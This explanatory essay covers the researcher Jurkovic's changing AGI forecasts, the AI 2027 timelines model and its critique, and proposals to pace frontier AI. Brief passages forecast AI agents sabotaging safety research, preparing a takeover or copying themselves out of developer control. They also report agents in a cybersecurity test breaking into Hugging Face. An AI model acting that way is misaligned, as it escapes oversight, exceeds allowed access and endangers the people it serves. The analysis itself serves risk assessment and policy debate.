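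Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its broadest conclusions and describe what was missing, and it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress.

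In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Within a week of METR's two publications, the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario had moved their own dates forward, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

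## How have Jurkovic's AGI forecasts changed, and what does Jurkovic say should be done?

In December 2024, Jurkovic gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by the end of 2027. Jurkovic moved that date to the end of 2029 in February 2026, then back to the end of 2027 that November. Jurkovic now wants AI companies or governments to sharply slow the development of the most advanced AI within 6 to 12 months.

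### The three-year scenario

Jurkovic published the first forecast in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* while still a Harvard student. The post draws on several small workshops Jurkovic had led on planning for early AGI, with about 50 participants in all, though Jurkovic describes the content as mostly personal views. Jurkovic had also taken part in several wargames, in which players act out how companies and governments might behave as AGI approaches, and had co-led one. The post assumes the 2027 date and discusses what would follow from it.

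In the scenario, AI assistants can do most two-hour software tasks by the end of 2025, and AI agents can do coding tasks lasting several days by the end of 2026. The US government then takes close control of the AI companies, nearly nationalizing them. From 2027, AI agents do most of the companies' work, and AGI arrives by the end of that year. By the end of 2028, people can no longer contribute to the technical research.

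The predictions for 2025 were slightly too high. Jurkovic had expected AI to score about 85% on SWE-bench by the end of June. In a later comment on the post, Jurkovic wrote that the predictions had held up "pretty well" overall but had slightly overestimated scores on SWE-bench and OSWorld, a test of using a computer. They had also overestimated scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and how much public attention AI would get.

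The prediction about two-hour tasks is harder to judge. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year. If that pace held until December, the best model's horizon grew from about one hour in February to nearly five hours. By that measure, AI could do most two-hour tasks, though METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work.

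The coding prediction for 2026 did well. Naam's reconstruction puts the horizon of the best AI in September 2026 at about 27 hours, or more than three working days. The political prediction failed, since the government had not taken over the AI companies by early December.

Jurkovic's career advice was to join one of the few organizations likely to influence what happens, and to skip intermediate steps. Jurkovic suggested that someone planning to spend a year at an unimportant company to gain credentials should consider applying to an AGI company straight away. Researchers outside the companies were advised to multiply the importance of their work by the chance that a company will use it. A rough test of that chance is whether employees would share the work on their internal Slack. Jurkovic also advised readers to avoid drugs, debt and "shady people", because the best jobs were expected to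 require a security clearance. Readers were also told to plan year by year and to look after their health, since the work would still last years.

One reader asked why anyone should expect to make a difference if AGI was so close. Jurkovic replied that many research areas could still benefit from more people and that policy work could use many more. Short timelines may make the problem harder, but they also mean that each additional person contributes a larger share of the total effort.

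Another reader offered to bet Jurkovic $10,000 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would not arrive by the end of the decade. Jurkovic's median forecast for superintelligence was mid-2029, later than the AGI forecast mainly because treaties, pauses, sabotage or war might delay it. Jurkovic declined the bet, partly because it was unclear what money would be worth after superintelligence or whether anyone would be alive to collect it.

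### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

In April 2025 Jurkovic contributed to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) and forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated when the scenario's first major milestone would arrive. *Timelines Forecast* lists Jurkovic's affiliation as Harvard University and "part-time intern at METR".

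The milestone is a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Specifically, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI does not have to choose what to research.

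The forecasters used two models and then adjusted the results for outside factors such as geopolitics and the economy. The table gives each median, with the 80% interval in brackets.

| | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time-horizon trend | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | not estimated |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
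| Overall forecast | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The first model estimates how long the best AI's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes in March 2025, would take to reach the length a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median estimate of that length was 1.5 working months, or about 250 hours. That is roughly 1,000 times as long as 15 minutes, so reaching it takes ten doublings, or 45 months at 4.5 months each.

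Jurkovic gave a 40% chance that the doublings would speed up, with each taking 10% less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months,

which is about 29 months for ten doublings.

Lifland thought a time horizon of six months on real work would be enough, but required ten working years on METR's scale. Lifland thought the scale overstated AI's abilities because its tasks were tidy and most of the people METR timed were not top experts. Jurkovic pointed out that those people themselves scored a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outdo engineers at many coding tasks long before its own horizon reached years.

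| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | At a constant 4.5 months | If each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic: 1.5 working months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Lifland: 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's requirement is about 80 times Jurkovic's. This difference adds more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but only about eight months if it shrinks. Forecasts that assume a shrinking doubling time can therefore give similar dates despite a very large disagreement about what AI has to be able to do.

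The calculations above leave out several parts of the model. Lifland and Jurkovic added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they release. They also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, which makes the forecast date earlier. The published medians come from running the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

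The second model starts when AI does about as well as the best human on RE-Bench. It then adds the time needed to overcome each remaining obstacle, such as handling a large codebase. At the 2024 rate of progress, Jurkovic's median estimates add up to about 33 months, Lifland's to about 43 and FutureSearch's to about 75.

The largest difference was over work without automatic feedback. Jurkovic thought AI would need three more months of progress to manage without tests that check its answers, while FutureSearch's forecasters thought it would need 18 months. They noted that AI agents had checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts. METR's later finding that AI still did worse on tasks needing judgment somewhat supports FutureSearch's caution.

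### The critique and the coding error

In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model. titotal mainly objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had given too much weight to shrinking doubling times without good evidence. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028, whatever time horizon it starts from.

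titotal also showed that many different curves fit the past data, and that running the model backward gave implausible results for earlier years. The conclusion was that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little support.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, parts of which Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote, the team agreed that many curves fit the data but defended the accelerating one. By their definition, an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which it could reach in a finite time only if the doublings sped up. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a one-year task should find a two-year task only a little harder.

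The first argument depends on how an AI's horizon is defined. Lifland and Jurkovic had acknowledged that METR scores an AI on whether it succeeds, regardless of how well people do. An AI could beat people at tasks of every length and still fail more often as tasks get longer, so its horizon would stay finite. The second argument is more persuasive, but it does not explain why each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last rather than, say, 3%.

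titotal also found a mistake in the code. The model was supposed to increase the effect of AI on research gradually, but the code increased it too early. For example, if AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the factor halfway through should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. Correcting this moved the median for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

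Together, the corrections and improvements, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. The published table has no corrected figures for Jurkovic, so it is unclear how far Jurkovic's forecast would have moved.

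On life decisions, the team answered that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for instance, already assumes something about how long lawyers will be needed. This is a good reason to make forecasts, but a choice that would turn out badly if AGI came late needs more support than a model whose median can move by two years when people check it.

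### From 2027 to 2029 and back

Jurkovic's forecasts concern different milestones and make different assumptions, so the dates below are not strictly comparable.

| When Jurkovic made the forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AGI | End of 2027 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| February 12, 2026 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| November 13, 2026 | Superintelligence, without a slowdown | Perhaps early 2028 |
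| November 17, 2026 | AGI, without a deliberate slowdown | End of 2027 |

In February 2026 Jurkovic said the date was later because the 2025 predictions had been a little too high and because the progress that did happen had affected AI research and everyday use less than expected. Jurkovic still stood by the career advice.

Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo instead moved their forecasts earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead reported that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

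Jurkovic returned to a 2027 forecast in November mainly because of METR's report that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), Jurkovic cites Greenblatt's observation that the AI 2027 scenario does not reach this speedup until about March 2027. Jurkovic concluded that real progress in AI research ability was ahead of a scenario that had already seemed extremely fast.

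The comparison depends on a single uncertain estimate. If the true speedup were near the low end of METR's range, the claim that reality is ahead of the scenario would be weaker. The report also did not directly measure the effect of better benchmark scores on work in the wider world, which is what had made Jurkovic more cautious in February.

Other forecasters also shortened their timelines in response to the report. Mowshowitz (2026) lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also discusses the many skeptics. Häggström (2026) reports in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, considers it plausible that AI systems could overthrow the US government within 6 to 12 months, though Christiano stresses that the timing is very uncertain.

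People with shorter timelines have recently forecast AI progress more accurately. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly all of them had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the least accurate. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

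That record does not settle how far AI still is from doing 95% of remote work. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier discussion, three people who knew the same evidence and had each spent hundreds of hours on the question disagreed widely about when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo gave a median of 4 years, Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch, gave 40.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a writer named Tsvi debates a researcher who largely accepts the AI 2027 picture, and argues that AGI within ten years is not extremely likely. Tsvi thinks people trying to prevent extinction put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes soon. Even Jurkovic's own median leaves a 50% chance that AGI comes after 2027, so some slower work would still have time to help.

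### The case for slowing down within a year

Jurkovic proposes pacing, which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a stated level of ability. A pause is the strictest form of pacing.

The argument in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* starts from the expectation that AI will dramatically speed up AI research in 2027. The leading company may not have solved alignment by then. If it has not, Jurkovic thinks that in a substantial share of cases the only way to avoid catastrophe is aggressive pacing or a pause within the next 6 to 12 months. Yet most people doing nontechnical AI safety work are following plans that are unlikely to pay off that soon. Jurkovic thinks they should probably switch to one of three approaches:

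- **Persuading the AI companies** to slow down or pause without waiting for any government.
- **Lobbying California** for a law or executive order that would require it.
- **Lobbying Congress or the Trump administration**, but only if there is a major incident in the next six months. It would have to be about ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

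Jurkovic recommends that technical researchers outside the companies measure AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies divide their computing power. Without such measurements, nobody could tell whether a company was keeping to a pause. Jurkovic says outside researchers should also work inside the companies to investigate incidents and look for misaligned behavior or hidden abilities, and that company employees should give them the access and time they need. METR already does similar work. Jurkovic also wants some people to keep working on alignment and on controlling the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence does arrive soon.

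This gives outsiders a larger role than they had in the 2024 scenario. In that scenario, Jurkovic left the AI safety community off the list of important players and expected outside researchers to become irrelevant once AI did most of the research. Outside evaluators are central to the 2026 plan, although Jurkovic wants them to act before AI reaches that point.

One reader objected that companies could leave California if the state forced them to pause. Jurkovic answered that leaving would slow them down, because they could lose months of progress and many employees if they had to stop doing AI research in the state. They would also lose customers and goodwill if they refused to serve Californians. This reply is reasonable if a company has to move quickly, but less so if it has time to prepare while lawmakers debate.

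Enforcing a pause internationally is another difficulty. Jurkovic thought a pause within the United States would mostly need outside evaluators with the kind of access AI companies have already allowed. A worldwide pause would need more, such as a way to verify that a computer chip is only running existing AI models, not training new ones.

In another post, *We urgently need to practice before we can pause*, Jurkovic disagrees with people who would save a pause for the most dangerous moment because they think the world may get only one. In a shorter note, Jurkovic describes pacing as a set of actions that companies can practice, most of which get easier once there is a precedent. Companies could start with small restrictions that they can verify for each other and the public. In the same note, Jurkovic puts the chance of a sane global agreement on AI above 20%, but thinks companies will more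 likely than not set off a cycle of AI improving AI within three years.

The plan is much more useful if the short timelines are right. If AGI is ten years away, moving most nontechnical people onto campaigns with a one-year deadline would take them away from slower work, such as training officials or negotiating treaties. Jurkovic could answer that early practice with pacing would still be useful later. That is true of the measurements and small agreements, but less true of an emergency campaign for a full pause, which might be harder to repeat if the predicted danger did not appear.

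Jurkovic's personal advice has also become more urgent. Jurkovic says people reluctant to move to Washington or the San Francisco Bay Area should treat 2027 and 2028 there as a long work trip, since those may be the most important years. Jurkovic makes an exception for people who think they may die within a year and would rather spend that time with loved ones elsewhere.

### Forecasts for 2027 and the Thanksgiving letter

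Jurkovic has also published forecasts of specific events before July 1, 2027:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The costliest cyberattack in history, above the $10 billion of the NotPetya attack | 60% |
| A company loses days of work defending itself against one or more AI agents | 50% |
| AI agents caught seriously sabotaging safety research at an AI lab, or preparing for a takeover | 30% |
| Public reports that a near-frontier AI copied itself out of its developer's control without human instruction | 25% |
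| A cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya | 10% |
| A power cut lasting over a day for more than 10 million people, in a country not at war | 5% |
| An amateur assassinates an important political figure with substantial help from AI agents | 5% |
| An AI-enabled biological weapon spreads that eventually kills more people than COVID did | 1% |

If an AI did escape, Jurkovic thought there was a 50% chance that its developer could not be sure of having deleted every copy. Combined with the 25% chance of escape above, that gives about a one in eight chance of an AI at large with no clear way to remove it. Jurkovic found the assassination and biological weapon figures hard to estimate, and noted that the events are correlated, so one bad year could make many of the forecasts look too low at once. The forecasts about the power cut and the two record cyberattacks do not require AI to be the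 cause, so they could come true without supporting Jurkovic's view of AI.

Jurkovic gave the starkest estimate on November 26, 2026, in an open letter on X called "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones". Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, quotes Jurkovic as writing that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, the chance of humanity being "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 is similar to a coin toss. Jurkovic also gave a 5% to 20% chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027 because AI has taken over or daily life is badly disrupted.

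Jurkovic's coin-toss estimate assumes that no substantial slowdown happens, so it is not an overall estimate of the risk. It also includes outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future. In the letter, Jurkovic called for strict international rules and asked readers to raise the issue with their political representatives. Jurkovic also advised keeping two weeks of food and water at home, along with some cash in case online banking stops working.

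These are Jurkovic's own views. Faisal reports that Jurkovic presented the figures in the letter as personal assessments and has acknowledged seeing more risk than many peers do. Jurkovic also writes the LessWrong posts in the first person, and METR has not adopted the coin-toss estimate in its published reports. METR reviewed Anthropic's models and judged the risk of catastrophe from them to be low, but it was assessing the AI of July 2026, while Jurkovic's estimate is mostly about systems that do not exist yet.
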